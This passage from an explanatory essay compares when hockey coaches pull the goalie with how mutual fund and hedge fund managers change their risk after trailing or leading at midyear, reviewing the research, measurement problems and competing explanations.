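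*A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, a later paper by Zaman and Tan in the magazine *Chance*, adds the position of the puck to the model. Zaman and Tan assume that a team cannot concede in the next ten seconds if the puck is at the opponent's end, and cannot score if it is at its own end. They also assume that a coach who changes his mind needs a minute to get his goalie back. For a team trailing by one goal, the best time to pull the goalie is with 9:10 left if the puck is at the opponent's end, 5:30 if it is in the middle, and only ten seconds if it is at the team's own end.

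Near the crossover, the two choices are worth almost the same, so a slight advantage is enough to change which one is better. This is why ten seconds of safety moves the answer by more than three minutes, and why a figure like 6:10 should not be taken as precise to the second.

### What coaches do

Art Ross of the Boston Bruins is credited with the first pull of a goalie in the NHL, in the last minute of a playoff game in 1931. The timing had barely changed by 2007–08, when, according to Beaudoin and Swartz, coaches typically pulled the goalie with one minute left if they were one goal behind and with a minute and a half left if they were two behind.

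Coaches began pulling their goalies earlier around 2014. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) covers seven seasons from 2013–14 and finds that the average pull with a one-goal deficit came about 30 seconds earlier by the end of that period. Teams that were behind in the last two minutes pulled their goalie 98% of the time, and in most of the exceptions the deciding goal came too late for a pull. Yost (2018), in *Data is influencing the strategy behind pulling goaltenders*, put the historical average at about 70 seconds left and found coaches pulling with around two minutes left in the first weeks of the 2018–19 season.

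Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, wrote on the league's website that teams now pull the goalie earlier largely because of analytics. He says the favoured time is with two and a half minutes left when a team is one goal behind, and with four to four and a half minutes left when it is two behind. This is a coach's account of the advice, and teams may pull later on average. Following the advice for a one-goal deficit would capture most of the benefit in Asness and Brown's model. The advice for a two-goal deficit is further from the model's optimal time, which is with thirteen minutes left.

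Goals into empty nets also rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*.

Hockey Graphs counts pulling the goalie as a success if the trailing team at least ties the game in regulation. Teams that were one goal behind succeeded about 15% of the time. This is close to the model's estimate that a team that pulls its goalie with a minute and a half left has a 14% chance of scoring the next goal. With the goalie in place, a team's chance of scoring at all in that time would be about 6%. Teams that were two goals behind succeeded about 1% of the time, or in 25 games over seven seasons, and no team came back from three behind.

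For the 2023–24 season, Deseret News reported 34 games in which a team tied the score late with an extra skater and went on to win, and 446 goals into empty nets. The 34 games exclude those in which a team tied the score but lost in overtime, which still earned it a point. Even so, people who watch hockey will see the gamble fail far more often than it succeeds.

Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies* uses 70 games involving the Edmonton Oilers to argue against pulling the goalie. The team without a goalie scored a tying goal in only four of them, and the leading team scored into the empty net in 36. But nearly all of the trailing teams would have lost anyway. Judging the tactic requires knowing how many would have tied the game with a goalie in the net, and 70 games with deficits of different sizes are too few to show that.

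### Why coaches wait

For most of the NHL's history, then, trailing teams took too little risk for their own good. Asness and Brown attribute this mainly to coaches' fear of blame. If a coach pulls his goalie when 2–0 down with ten minutes left and loses 5–0, people will blame him. If he waits until the last minute and loses 2–1, they will say his players fought hard and were unlucky. The margin of defeat affects the coach's reputation and career but not the team's place in the standings, so he has less reason to gamble than his team does. Fear of dismissal may also discourage fund managers from taking risks.

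There is plenty of evidence that people do judge the move by its result. The Ringer's *How Hockey’s Golden Age of Goalie Goals Explains the State of Sports* (2025) quotes newspapers from 1931 that called Ross's experiment "daring" but also "a gesture of defeat". In a junior playoff game in 2009, Patrick Roy, a famous goalie turned coach, pulled his own goalie when three goals behind with more than twelve minutes left and two opponents off for penalties. The other team scored into the empty net, and callers to radio shows called the strategy stupid. When Beaudoin and Swartz simulated the same situation at NHL scoring rates, Roy's approach earned 0.081 points on average, against 0.066 for normal practice. (Junior teams score more often, so they do not claim that he was right in that league.)

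This evidence shows that coaches have something to fear from pulling the goalie early, but not that any coach has lost his job over it or that coaches who do it get less credit for winning.

A different explanation is that people dislike choices that could end their chances at once. Behavioral Scientist's *Sudden-Death Aversion* describes a bias towards avoiding an immediate loss even when this lowers the overall chance of winning. The main evidence comes from American football and basketball. Suppose a basketball team is two points behind with time for one last shot. If it makes half of its two-point shots and has an even chance in overtime, shooting for two gives it a 25% chance of winning. A three-point shot that goes in a third of the time gives it a 33% chance. Missing either shot loses the game, but the two-point shot is more likely to go in and keep the team in the game. The researchers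 examined how often professional teams choose the slower route to a win, and ran controlled experiments to check that the bias was not confined to sport.

Pulling the goalie early has much the same appeal and drawback. With 6:10 left, pulling at once gives the opponent a 62% chance of scoring next, and that goal would make a comeback unlikely with minutes still to play. If the coach waits until the last minute, the team will probably still be within one goal when he acts. The parallel is imperfect because a hockey team that concedes can still recover. The basketball and football results make this explanation plausible for hockey coaches but don't test it in hockey.

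The two explanations are easy to confuse. Chicago Booth Review presents Asness and Brown's work under the heading of sudden death, but the reason it gives is reputation. A coach who fears blame should pull the goalie earlier once fans and reporters accept the idea, while one who simply hates sudden death has no such reason to change. The shift toward earlier pulls since 2014 followed a good deal of published research and press coverage, which fits the blame explanation. Zaman and Tan write that coaches "need air cover", and suggest that having the puck at the opponent's end gives them a justification fans will accept. Lambert says that sustained possession there often prompts coaches to pull today, though that is also when the move is most likely to work.

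But the shift would look the same if coaches hadn't known the right time to pull the goalie and then learned it. Beaudoin and Swartz describe coaches as relying on conventional wisdom, and quote Andy Murray, then an NHL head coach, giving the rule as with one minute left when a goal behind and two minutes left when two behind. The Soviet coach Viktor Tikhonov never pulled his goalie. His team lost to American college players at the 1980 Olympics after spending the last ten minutes one goal behind with its goalie in the net. One of his defensemen later said they had never practised playing with six skaters.

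Hockey Graphs found no sign that, from December onwards, teams within two points of a playoff place pulled their goalies earlier than other teams. This counts against the idea that coaches weigh blame against points game by game, because they should then pull the goalie sooner when points matter more. But a coach in a playoff race may also have more to fear from critics, so the two pressures could cancel out. A simpler explanation is that most coaches were following the habit of the league.

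## Why a trailing fund manager might take more risk

A hockey league's rules state what a win and a tie are worth, but much of the reward for a mutual fund's high rank isn't written in any contract. The fund company charges a percentage of assets, typically 0.25% to 0.60% according to strategy+business, and that percentage is the same whether the fund finishes first or last. Rank affects how much money investors leave with the company, and therefore how much it collects in fees.

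If investors rush into the top funds and are slow to leave the bottom ones, the company has a convex payoff: a reward that rises steeply for very good results and falls little for very bad ones. A wider spread of possible results then raises the average reward. Suppose a fund has $1 billion, charges 0.5%, and attracts or loses money as follows. (The flows are invented, and the example leaves out the fund's own investment gains and losses.)

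| Finish | Investors add or withdraw | Next year's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +$400 million | $7.00 million |
| Middle | +$50 million | $5.25 million |
| Bottom | −$50 million | $4.75 million |

A fund that plays safe and finishes in the middle earns its company $5.25 million. A fund that gambles, with an equal chance of finishing at the top or the bottom, earns $5.875 million on average. The extra $625,000 depends on investors being slow to leave. If a fund that finished at the bottom lost $300 million in assets instead of $50 million, its company would earn only $3.5 million in fees, and the gamble would earn the same on average as the safe choice.

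The gamble can be profitable for the company even if it is bad for investors. If it lowers the fund's expected return by one percentage point, investors lose $10 million on average, while the company loses about $50,000 in fees.

### How investors respond to rankings

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, measured flows for 690 American share funds between 1971 and 1990. They defined a fund's flow as its growth beyond what its returns would produce. A fund that starts the year with $100 million, earns 10% and ends with $130 million has a flow of 20%. They compared each fund's flow with its rank in the previous year among funds with the same objective.

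In the top fifth, climbing five percentiles brought in extra money worth 8.4% of the fund's assets. The same climb elsewhere brought in between nothing and 1.4%, and in the bottom fifth rank made virtually no difference. Most of the data left out funds that had closed, which could have hidden withdrawals from the worst funds. For 1987 to 1990, however, Sirri and Tufano also had data on closed funds, and when they counted each closure as a loss of all the fund's money, investors' money still responded much less to rank at the bottom than at the top.

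Sirri and Tufano argue that comparing hundreds of funds takes effort, so people buy the ones they hear about through advertising and the press. High returns attracted the most money at funds with high fees, and Sirri and Tufano treat high fees as a sign of heavy marketing.

These estimates also show which funds gain most from a gamble. The table applies them to two gambles that leave a fund's average finish unchanged. In the small one, the fund is equally likely to finish 15 percentiles higher or lower. In the large one, it finishes at either the 95th percentile or the 5th. A fund heading for the 20th percentile would have a one-in-six chance of finishing at the 95th.

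| Fund is heading for | Average extra inflow, small gamble | Average extra inflow, large gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 0.8% of assets | 5.8% of assets |
| 50th percentile | −0.1% | 12.3% |
| 80th percentile | 12.2% | 19.7% |

A trailing fund gains from a gamble only if the gamble is big enough to lift it into the top fifth. Convex flows therefore give trailing funds a reason to take risk, but the incentive is strongest for a fund just outside the top fifth, which is already well ahead of most of its rivals. Investors also seem to dislike risk itself, which slightly reduces the gain from gambling. An increase in the standard deviation of monthly returns from 5% to 6% was associated with a reduction in flows of about 1% of assets, though that estimate is only marginally significant.

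Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how investor flows depended on returns for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. They did not assume a shape for this relationship, and found that it could give a fund an incentive to take either more or less risk, depending on its return so far that year. They then compared funds' shareholdings in September and December, and found that funds had changed their risk in the direction of that incentive. According to Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, Chevalier and Ellison found that winning funds had a larger incentive to add risk than losing funds. This agrees with the table and conflicts with the simple story about trailing managers.

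### The dispute over convex flows

Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, argue that the convex relationship between performance and fund flows is a statistical mistake. Funds differ in how strongly their investors react to performance, and pooling them can make the relationship look convex even if it is linear for each fund.

Pooled data can make the relationship between performance and flows look convex even when it is linear for every fund. Suppose some funds have sluggish investors, who add or withdraw 1% of assets for each point by which the fund beats or trails the average, while others have alert investors, who move 4% for each point. If most of the poor performers in the data have sluggish investors and most of the good performers have alert ones, funds ten points behind will appear to lose about 10% of their assets and funds ten points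 ahead to gain about 40%. But a fund with alert investors would still lose 40% if it fell ten points behind, so its company would gain nothing on average from a symmetric gamble.

Spiegel and Zhang reproduced the convex curve with the usual measure, flow as a percentage of a fund's assets, and found that it largely disappeared once they allowed for such differences between funds. When they measured each fund's share of the market instead, they found no convexity. They conclude that the relationship between flows and returns is linear.

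Not everyone has accepted that convexity is an artefact. Chen and colleagues still described convex flows as an empirical observation in 2024. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* offers some indirect support, because it links a fall in convexity to a fall in managers' risk shifting. We would not expect managers' behaviour to change along with a mere artefact. Still, the two could have declined together for unrelated reasons, and the finding does not resolve Spiegel and Zhang's point about pooling different funds.

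Managers may also have acted on a mistaken belief. A manager who expects a top finish to attract a lot of new money has the same reason to gamble whether or not the expectation is correct.

### Midyear winners and losers

Brown and colleagues (1996) had data on 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and treated each calendar year from 1980 as a separate tournament. Jans and Otten later applied the method to British funds and describe it step by step.

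For each fund and year, the researcher calculates the total return from January to July. Funds above the median are midyear winners and the rest are midyear losers. The next step is to compare each fund's volatility after July with its volatility before:

risk ratio = σ(August to December) / σ(January to July).

If a fund's monthly returns had a standard deviation of 4% up to July and 5% afterwards, its ratio is 1.25. The prediction is that losers will have higher ratios than winners. This can hold even if losers take no more risk than before, because a calmer market can lower everyone's ratio. Brown and colleagues got their clearest result when they divided the year at July, which they considered a natural dividing point because managers revise their strategies in the month after the second-quarter rankings come out.

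Finally, the researcher splits the ratios at their median too, which gives four groups: losers with high or low ratios, and winners with high or low ratios. If midyear rank were unrelated to later risk, each group would contain about 25% of the funds. Brown and colleagues found that losers increased their volatility more than winners did.

This test counts funds and does not measure how much riskier the losers became, so a small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. With 2,500 observations, each covering one fund in one year, the result would be significant if 52% of losers and 48% of winners had high ratios. Nearly half of the losers would then be doing the opposite of what the theory predicts.

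The test also cannot show whether losers took more risk or winners took less. The researcher splits both returns and ratios at the median, so the number of losers with high ratios always equals the number of winners with low ones, whichever group changed its behaviour. Chen and colleagues' model, in which only the leader changes behaviour, could therefore produce the same table as the textbook account.

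Jans and Otten report that Brown and colleagues found this pattern only in 1986 to 1991, with nothing significant in 1980 to 1985. In strategy+business, Brown and Starks say it was much stronger in the last few years of the sample, and link this to the growing attention business journalists paid to fund rankings from the mid-1980s.

That explanation fits the theory, since rankings can attract money only if investors see them. But the industry was also growing quickly, and a dozen yearly tournaments are too few to separate the effect of publicity from the effects of other changes. Other researchers have since disputed how risk was measured and whether the pattern holds in later data.

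### What managers' contracts reward

The percentage fee goes to the fund company, but an individual manager usually chooses the shares. Orphanides (1997), in *Compensation Incentives and Risk Taking Behavior*, studied how funds' risk varied within the year and concluded that incentive pay substantially influenced it. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019), in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, examined managers' contracts using the pay descriptions that American funds have to publish.

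Research shows that about four-fifths of fund managers earn a bonus that depends on how their fund performs against a stated benchmark, such as a share index. American law requires any performance fee paid to the fund company to fall after poor results as much as it rises after good ones. But the manager's bonus grows as the fund moves further ahead of its benchmark and stops at zero if the fund falls behind.

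Suppose the bonus is proportional to the number of points by which a fund beats its benchmark. If the manager expects to finish x points ahead (x is negative for a fund that is behind), and luck has a standard deviation of σ, the bonus is proportional to

max(0, x + σZ),

where Z again comes from the standard bell curve. Raising σ by one point adds φ(x/σ) points to the average bonus, where φ is the height of that curve. This is 0.40 when the manager is level with the benchmark, 0.24 when she is one standard deviation away and 0.05 when she is two away. It makes no difference whether she is ahead or behind, because the curve is symmetric. Finance textbooks call this sensitivity to volatility the option's vega.

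So this bonus gives managers close to their benchmark the strongest reason to gamble, and those far behind it much less reason. Lee and his co-authors tested this on 3,265 American share funds between 2000 and 2013. Managers whose midyear return was close to the benchmark's increased risk the most in the second half of the year. The effect was strongest in funds whose contracts named a clear benchmark, and funds without performance pay showed no effect.

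Fund companies choose their contracts, so other differences between funds that offer a bonus and funds that don't could explain the result. But the effect remained when the researchers compared funds that were similar in other observable ways, and it disappeared when they assigned each fund a benchmark at random. A general tendency for funds' volatility to return to average would not explain why only managers with performance pay responded.

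In a direct comparison of the two explanations, a fund's midyear position against the median fund of the same style had no significant effect on risk after controlling for the fund's distance from its benchmark. This weakens the tournament explanation, because managers were responding to a convex payoff by trying to beat an index rather than one another.

Very poor performers were an exception, taking more risk as their results got worse. The paper attributes this to managers trying to save their jobs. The threat of being fired may discourage a manager with a secure job from taking risks, but it does little to restrain one who expects to be fired anyway. Managers who had more of their own money in the fund shifted risk less. The researchers used a method from Huang, Sialm and Zhang's *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* (2009) to estimate that risk shifting linked to managers' contracts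 cost investors about $26 billion a year.

### Outsourced funds

A fund company can also hire an outside firm to run a fund, and that firm could lose the contract if the fund performs poorly. *The Risk of Outsourcing* (Lee, Patel and Venkatesan, 2026) reports that more than 30% of American share funds used such advisers by 2024. The median adviser ran only one of these funds, so losing the contract could mean losing most of its business. After poor performance, outsourced funds were 60% more likely to close than funds run in-house.

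The study covers 1999 to 2024 and measures a fund's risk by how widely its daily returns vary around those of its benchmark. To measure the change in risk during a year, it divides the figure for the second half by the figure for the first. Outsourced and in-house funds both raised risk most when they were close to the benchmark at midyear, but the pattern was about twice as strong among outsourced funds. The coefficient on the squared distance from the benchmark was −1.643 for outsourced funds and −0.853 for in-house funds.

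If returns enter the calculation as decimals, as the size of the coefficients suggests, moving from level with the benchmark to ten points away lowers the risk ratio by 0.016 for an outsourced fund and 0.009 for an in-house one. The effect is nearly twice as large for outsourced funds, but it is small for both. The paper's abstract describes outsourced funds' conditional portfolio choices as about twice as risky, but this does not mean that their portfolios were twice as volatile.

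To test whether outsourcing caused the difference, the researchers used the number of funds a company already offered when it launched a new one. Companies with many funds for their size are more likely to need outside help, for reasons that should have little to do with how much risk the new fund will take. This method and a comparison of similar funds both supported a causal effect. Managers' bonuses affected risk shifting among in-house funds but had no detectable effect among outsourced ones. The researchers conclude that outside advisers care more about keeping the contract.

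Their explanation does not quite fit the pattern. If an adviser cares only about keeping the contract, and keeps it by finishing ahead of the benchmark, it is in the same position as L in her contest with W. A symmetric gamble helps an adviser that is behind, and helps most at about one standard deviation behind. It does nothing for an adviser exactly level with the benchmark and hurts one that is ahead. But the main regression squares the distance from the benchmark, so it treats funds ahead and behind alike. It can show that advisers near the benchmark take more risk, but not that the trailing ones are responsible.

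Fund companies can limit risk shifting by the advisers they hire. Risk shifting was lower when the adviser's name appeared in the fund's name, which put the adviser's reputation at stake, and when the adviser had offices near the fund company. Hiring several advisers for the same fund also helped, but mainly when the fund was underperforming. Risk shifting was 62% lower on average where companies used at least one of these arrangements.

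## Whether trailing funds really take more risk

Brown and colleagues reported in 1996 that funds that were behind at midyear raised their volatility more than funds that were ahead. Other researchers have since confirmed the result, found no difference, or found the opposite. They disagree partly about how fund managers behave, but also about how to measure a fund's risk.

### Monthly returns and reverting risk

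Researchers can't observe a fund's risk directly, so they estimate it from its returns. Brown and colleagues used monthly returns, which gave them only five numbers for August to December. A standard deviation calculated from five numbers is typically off by about a third. The typical error falls to about 7% with the hundred or so daily returns from the same months.

Random error of this kind only makes a pattern harder to see, but Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a bias that can create one. Using monthly returns, he found that poor performers raised their risk relative to better ones, much as the 1996 study had. The difference disappeared when he used daily returns for the same funds. He traced the discrepancy to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's.

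Suppose a fund's daily returns have a standard deviation of s, and each day's return has a correlation of ρ with the next day's but none with later ones. The variance of its return over a month of 21 trading days is then

21s² × (1 + 2ρ × 20/21).

If s is 1%, the monthly standard deviation is 4.6% when ρ is zero and 5.0% when ρ is 0.1. A fund whose ρ rose from zero to 0.1 at midyear would therefore have a risk ratio of 1.09, even though its daily swings were no bigger than before. If this happens more often to midyear losers than to winners, monthly data will show a tournament effect even if the losers did not raise their risk.

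Daily returns may also have problems. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, note that Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2005), using a relative measure of the bias, found it smaller in monthly returns than in daily ones.

A different problem, which Schwarz (2012) pointed out in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, is that sorting funds by returns in the first half of the year also tends to sort them by risk, and unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal.

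Suppose every fund normally has a volatility of 16%, but between January and June half of them happen to run at 20% and half at 12%. The market rises, so the riskier funds do better and make up 70% of the winners. The winners' average volatility is then 17.6% and the losers' is 14.4%. If every fund goes back to 16% after June, the winners appear to have cut risk to protect their lead and the losers to have raised it to catch up, although no fund has reacted to its rank. In a falling market, the riskier funds would mostly be losers, and the same return to 16% would make the losers look cautious.

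This would explain why researchers get different answers in different years. But after correcting for the bias, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind at midyear increased their risk, whatever the market had done in the first half.

Karoui and Meier (2015), in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests*, examine his claim that the bias affects every standard test. They agree that it affects tests that count funds in four groups, as the 1996 study did. But a regression can avoid much of the bias by comparing funds that had the same volatility in the first half.

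### Risk compared with what?

A fund can increase its risk of falling behind its rivals while reducing its risk of losing money. Investors who compare a fund with a share index often look at its tracking error, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the index's.

Suppose the index has a volatility of 15% over the rest of the year. L's fund holds much the same shares, plus some bets of her own that give it a tracking error of 3%. Its total volatility is √(15² + 3²), or 15.3%. If she moves 40% of the fund into cash, total volatility falls to 9.2%, but her tracking error rises to 6.3% because the fund now misses much of any rise or fall in the index. If she is three points behind the index and expects the same average return either way, the move doubles her chance of finishing ahead, from 16% to 32%. A researcher who looked only at total volatility would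 conclude that she had become more cautious.

Chen and Pennacchi (2009), in *Does Prior Performance Affect a Mutual Fund's Choice of Risk?*, found that trailing funds increased their tracking error but not necessarily their total risk.

The distinction also changes how to interpret Basak and Makarov's model, in which the leaders hold the more volatile portfolios. Managers in that model gain more of investors' money by beating the industry average by a lot than they lose by trailing it by a lot, so every manager wants to be as different from the average as possible. The leaders put everything into shares because they have more money to invest, and the same percentage move produces a bigger gain or loss. The trailing managers put everything into bonds, so their measured volatility is zero, but they are gambling for rank as much as the leaders are, by betting that the market will fall. Basak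 and Makarov therefore argue that Busse's results are not evidence against a tournament.

### Portfolios that drift

A fund's risk can change even if its manager doesn't trade, because the shares it holds can become more or less volatile. Shares that have done badly usually become more volatile. One explanation is debt. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 and owes $50, so its shares are worth $50. A $5 change in the value of the assets moves the shares by 10%. If the assets fall to $80, the shares are worth $30, and the same $5 change moves them by about 17%. A fund that falls behind because the shares it holds did badly may therefore become riskier without any trading.

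Karoui and Meier tested how much this matters, using 5,565 actively managed American share funds from 1991 to 2010. They ran the usual tournament regression on those funds, then on 570 index funds and 19,177 individual stocks. An index fund copies an index, so its manager isn't choosing risk to catch up with anyone, and a stock has no manager. The table shows the change in monthly standard deviation associated with ranking 10 percentiles higher at midyear. The tournament story predicts negative figures.

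| | 1991–2010 | 1991–2000 | 2001–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed funds | −0.06 points | +0.07 | −0.08 |
| Index funds | −0.95 | +1.13 | −1.60 |
| Individual stocks | −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The "tournament" pattern is stronger among index funds and stocks than among managed funds. It also reverses between the two decades for both index and managed funds. Managers' ambition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

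Karoui and Meier then used funds' published holdings to calculate how volatile each fund would have been if it had kept its December portfolio all year. Changes in this buy-and-hold volatility accounted for 65.9% of the variation in how funds' actual volatility changed between the two halves of the year. In a separate regression, the gap between actual and buy-and-hold volatility, which reflects trading, accounted for 33.2%. The two percentages overlap, so they can't be added together. A fund's midyear rank did not predict changes in the gap.

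They did find a small tournament effect in trades that managers made before the end of June. They also concede that a manager who watches her portfolio get riskier and leaves it alone may be doing so on purpose. Holdings show only what managers traded, not whether a manager willingly let the risk rise.

### Who changed their risk

Chen and colleagues used daily returns from 1999 to 2022, covering 58,419 fund-years (a fund-year is one fund in one year). They divided the funds into 12 styles, such as large growth companies or small value companies, and treated each style in each year as a separate tournament. Leaders were the top fifth of each style at the end of June, and trailing funds were the bottom fifth.

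Most earlier tests compared losers with winners. Chen and colleagues compared both with the middle three-fifths of funds, so we can see which group behaved unusually. The table shows how annualised volatility changed from the first half of the year to the second, excluding the 2008 financial crisis.

| | Change in volatility | Compared with the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | −2.402 points | −0.421 |
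| Middle group | −1.981 | – |
| Trailing funds | −2.318 | −0.337 |

Leading and trailing funds both cut their risk by more than the middle group did. The lock-in model predicts this for leading funds, but neither it nor the textbook account predicts it for trailing funds.

The table also shows how the older comparison can mislead. Trailing funds' volatility fell by 0.084 points less than leaders' did, so a researcher who compared only those two groups would find that trailing funds had raised their risk relative to leaders. That is true only because leaders cut their risk even more. If trailing funds had behaved exactly like the middle group, the gap would have been 0.421 points, all of it due to the leaders.

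A gap of 0.084 is too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. The gap is larger for risk that funds do not share with the market or with three other common patterns in share prices. By that measure, leaders cut their volatility by 0.560 points relative to the middle group, and trailing funds cut theirs by 0.120 points.

Funds in the top 5% of their style made nearly all of the leaders' cut in risk. They reduced total volatility by 1.90 points relative to the middle group, while the rest of the top fifth barely changed theirs. The cuts were also larger later in the year. When Chen and colleagues ranked funds at the end of November instead of June, leaders' volatility over the rest of the year was 0.821 points lower relative to the middle group, about twice the June figure. A lead is safer when less time remains, so this too fits the idea that leaders cut risk to lock in their position.

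Their best-known figure depends on a lead that few funds had. Each extra point of lead beyond the 80th percentile went with a further cut in volatility of 0.631 points, which implies that a fund ten points beyond that mark would cut its volatility by 6.31 points more than other leaders. But a fund at the 95th percentile was only 3.35 points beyond the 80th, against 1.53 points for the median leader, so the same estimate implies that its cut was only a little over one point larger than the median leader's.

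Schwarz's objection also applies here, in a slightly different form. Funds usually end up far ahead or far behind because they have taken unusual risks. If that risk then returns to normal, volatility will fall in both groups, most of all in the funds with the most extreme results. Chen and colleagues' main regressions do not control for first-half volatility. They reply that a general return to normal should affect both ends equally, whereas an extra point of distance went with a cut of 0.631 points for leaders and only 0.200 for trailing funds. But if the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them is only about 1.5 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about two. Risk returning to normal may therefore account for some of the apparent locking in, and for the puzzling caution of trailing funds.

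Trailing funds took slightly more risk late in the year. From the start of November, their total volatility was 0.196 points higher relative to the middle group. The increase disappears after adjusting for the market and other common patterns, so these funds were probably taking more market risk rather than making bolder bets on particular companies.

### The threat of removal

Chen and colleagues suggest that trailing managers may cut risk because they fear being fired. This threat is easy to add to the example of L.

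Suppose L's employer will fire her if she finishes the year more than four points behind the average fund. At midyear she is two points behind, so she can fall two more points behind and still keep her job. With σ = 2 for the rest of the year, she has a 16% chance of being fired. With σ = 4, the chance is 31%. If she cares mainly about keeping her job, she should take less risk.

Now suppose she is six points behind at midyear, which puts her two points below the line. Her chance of being fired is 84% with σ = 2 but only 69% with σ = 4, so the same threat now gives her a reason to take more risk.

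*Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking* (Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele, 2008) uses rising and falling markets to compare the threat of losing a job with the rewards for winning. After a falling market, investors put little new money into any fund, so even the best performer grows only slightly, and bonuses shrink because fund companies earn less. Companies also close more funds, dismiss more managers and open fewer new funds where those managers might find work. After a rising market, the rewards for a top finish are larger, and managers who lose their jobs can find new ones more easily.

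A study of 18,924 fund-years from 1980 to 2003 found that funds trailing at midyear raised their risk more than leading funds did when the market rose, and less when it fell. The difference grew with the size of the market's rise or fall.

To measure how much managers intended to change their funds' risk, Kempf and colleagues took each fund's midyear holdings and calculated how risky they would be if every share stayed as volatile as it had been in the first half. They then subtracted the fund's actual risk in the first half. A later rise in market volatility therefore can't affect the result.

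The result is still open to doubt, because managers moving back towards their usual portfolios would produce the same pattern. Risky funds tend to lead in rising markets and trail in falling ones, so losers would appear to add risk in good years and cut it in bad ones. Kempf and colleagues did find that managers whose funds had turned out riskier than intended cut risk afterwards, but allowing for this did not change their main results. Schwarz, however, corrected for the sorting bias and found that losers took more risk regardless of the market. These findings are hard to reconcile, and the threat of dismissal probably affects risk-taking less consistently than the theory or managers' own anxieties would suggest.

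Lee and colleagues, who studied managers' bonus contracts, found that risk shifting near the benchmark did not depend on any one year or period. If only the rewards and threats in the wider market mattered, risk shifting should have come and gone with them.

Researchers also disagree about the funds that are furthest behind. The example of L implies that their managers will gamble, and Lee and colleagues found that they did. But Chen and colleagues found that the further behind a fund was, the more it cut its risk. One reason a desperate manager might avoid risk, according to Kempf and colleagues, is that a catastrophic result could end her career in the industry, while after an ordinary failure she might lose only one job.

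*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* combines pay and dismissal in one model and predicts a U-shape, in which the best and worst performers both raise their risk relative to their peers. The best performers are freer to take risks because they are unlikely to lose their jobs. A test on a large sample of mutual fund managers supported the prediction. This is nearly the reverse of Chen and colleagues' finding that the best and worst performers both cut their risk, although the two studies cover different samples and measure risk differently.

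### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. They can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices, so their managers have more ways to change risk. Managers usually earn a percentage of assets plus a share of the profits. Most funds also have a high-water mark, so the manager gets no share of profits until the fund has recovered its past losses.

Andrews and Gadgil (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, used confidential filings that large funds must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their sample has 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022, and the median fund had $1.1 billion. They used monthly returns, but compared funds with the same first-half volatility and controlled for changes in autocorrelation and for money flowing in or out. These controls address much of what Busse and Schwarz objected to.

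Andrews and Gadgil found that the worst performers raised their volatility most. A fund ranked last at midyear increased its monthly standard deviation by about 0.2 percentage points more than one ranked first. This difference is modest, about a twentieth of the 4% average.

The best performers also raised their risk relative to the middle, though by less, so the result was again a U-shape. When Andrews and Gadgil looked at investment strategies separately, trailing funds took more risk in many of them. Leading funds did so mainly in three: betting on economic trends, mixing several strategies, and betting on price differences between related assets.

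By contrast, Stephen Brown and co-authors had found in 2001 that leading hedge funds cut their risk and trailing ones changed little. (These are not the Brown, Harlow and Starks of the mutual fund study.) Andrews and Gadgil suggest that the data sources explain much of the difference. The older study used a commercial database that funds join by choice. It contains mostly smaller funds, and some of them leave out or smooth over bad returns, which would hide the volatility being studied. Funds have less reason to do this in confidential filings that the law requires. The industry may also have changed since the older study.

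Hedge funds also responded to their own losses, separately from how they compared with rivals. Funds below their high-water mark at midyear raised their monthly standard deviation by 0.1 to 0.2 points more than funds above it. A market fall can push most funds below their high-water marks at once, so many may add risk together at a bad time.

Trailing funds increased their risk most when their investors could leave easily. In the bottom fifth, a fund whose investors could withdraw everything within 30 days raised its monthly standard deviation by 0.2 points more than one whose investors could withdraw nothing. The increase was also larger when five investors owned most of the fund, since losing one of them could take away much of its money. The threat of withdrawals seems to have encouraged risk instead of restraining it, as it would for a manager whose results are already poor enough to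 be fired for.

Among funds below their high-water marks, those that borrowed raised monthly volatility by 0.1 points less on average than those without loans, even though borrowing makes it easier to take more risk. Lenders may limit what a struggling fund can do, or its manager may fear having to sell assets to meet a demand for more collateral.

The link between poor performance and added risk was weaker when managers had their own money invested in the fund. For performance relative to other funds, this was mainly because leading managers took more risk when they had a stake, not because trailing managers took less.

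The filings also give some idea of how managers added risk. Trailing funds increased their exposure by about 10 percentage points of net assets more than their peers did, apparently through derivatives and other off-balance-sheet positions. They traded less, perhaps because they had moved into assets that are costly to sell. The leaders instead diverged from the rest of the industry, with returns that followed a hedge fund index less closely.

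### What the gambles cost

Investors might not mind risk shifting if it raised their returns. Huang and colleagues compared funds that raised their risk with funds that kept it steady, using the holdings of 2,335 American share funds between 1980 and 2006. To measure the change in risk, they calculated how volatile a fund's current holdings would have been over the previous three years and subtracted the volatility of the fund's actual returns. Both figures cover the same period, so a change in market volatility cannot by itself be mistaken for a manager's decision to change risk.

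The funds that raised their risk most went on to earn 2.6% a year less than their exposure to common market patterns would predict. Funds with steady risk fell short of their predicted return by 0.7% a year. The difference between the two shortfalls is about $190 a year on a $10,000 investment.

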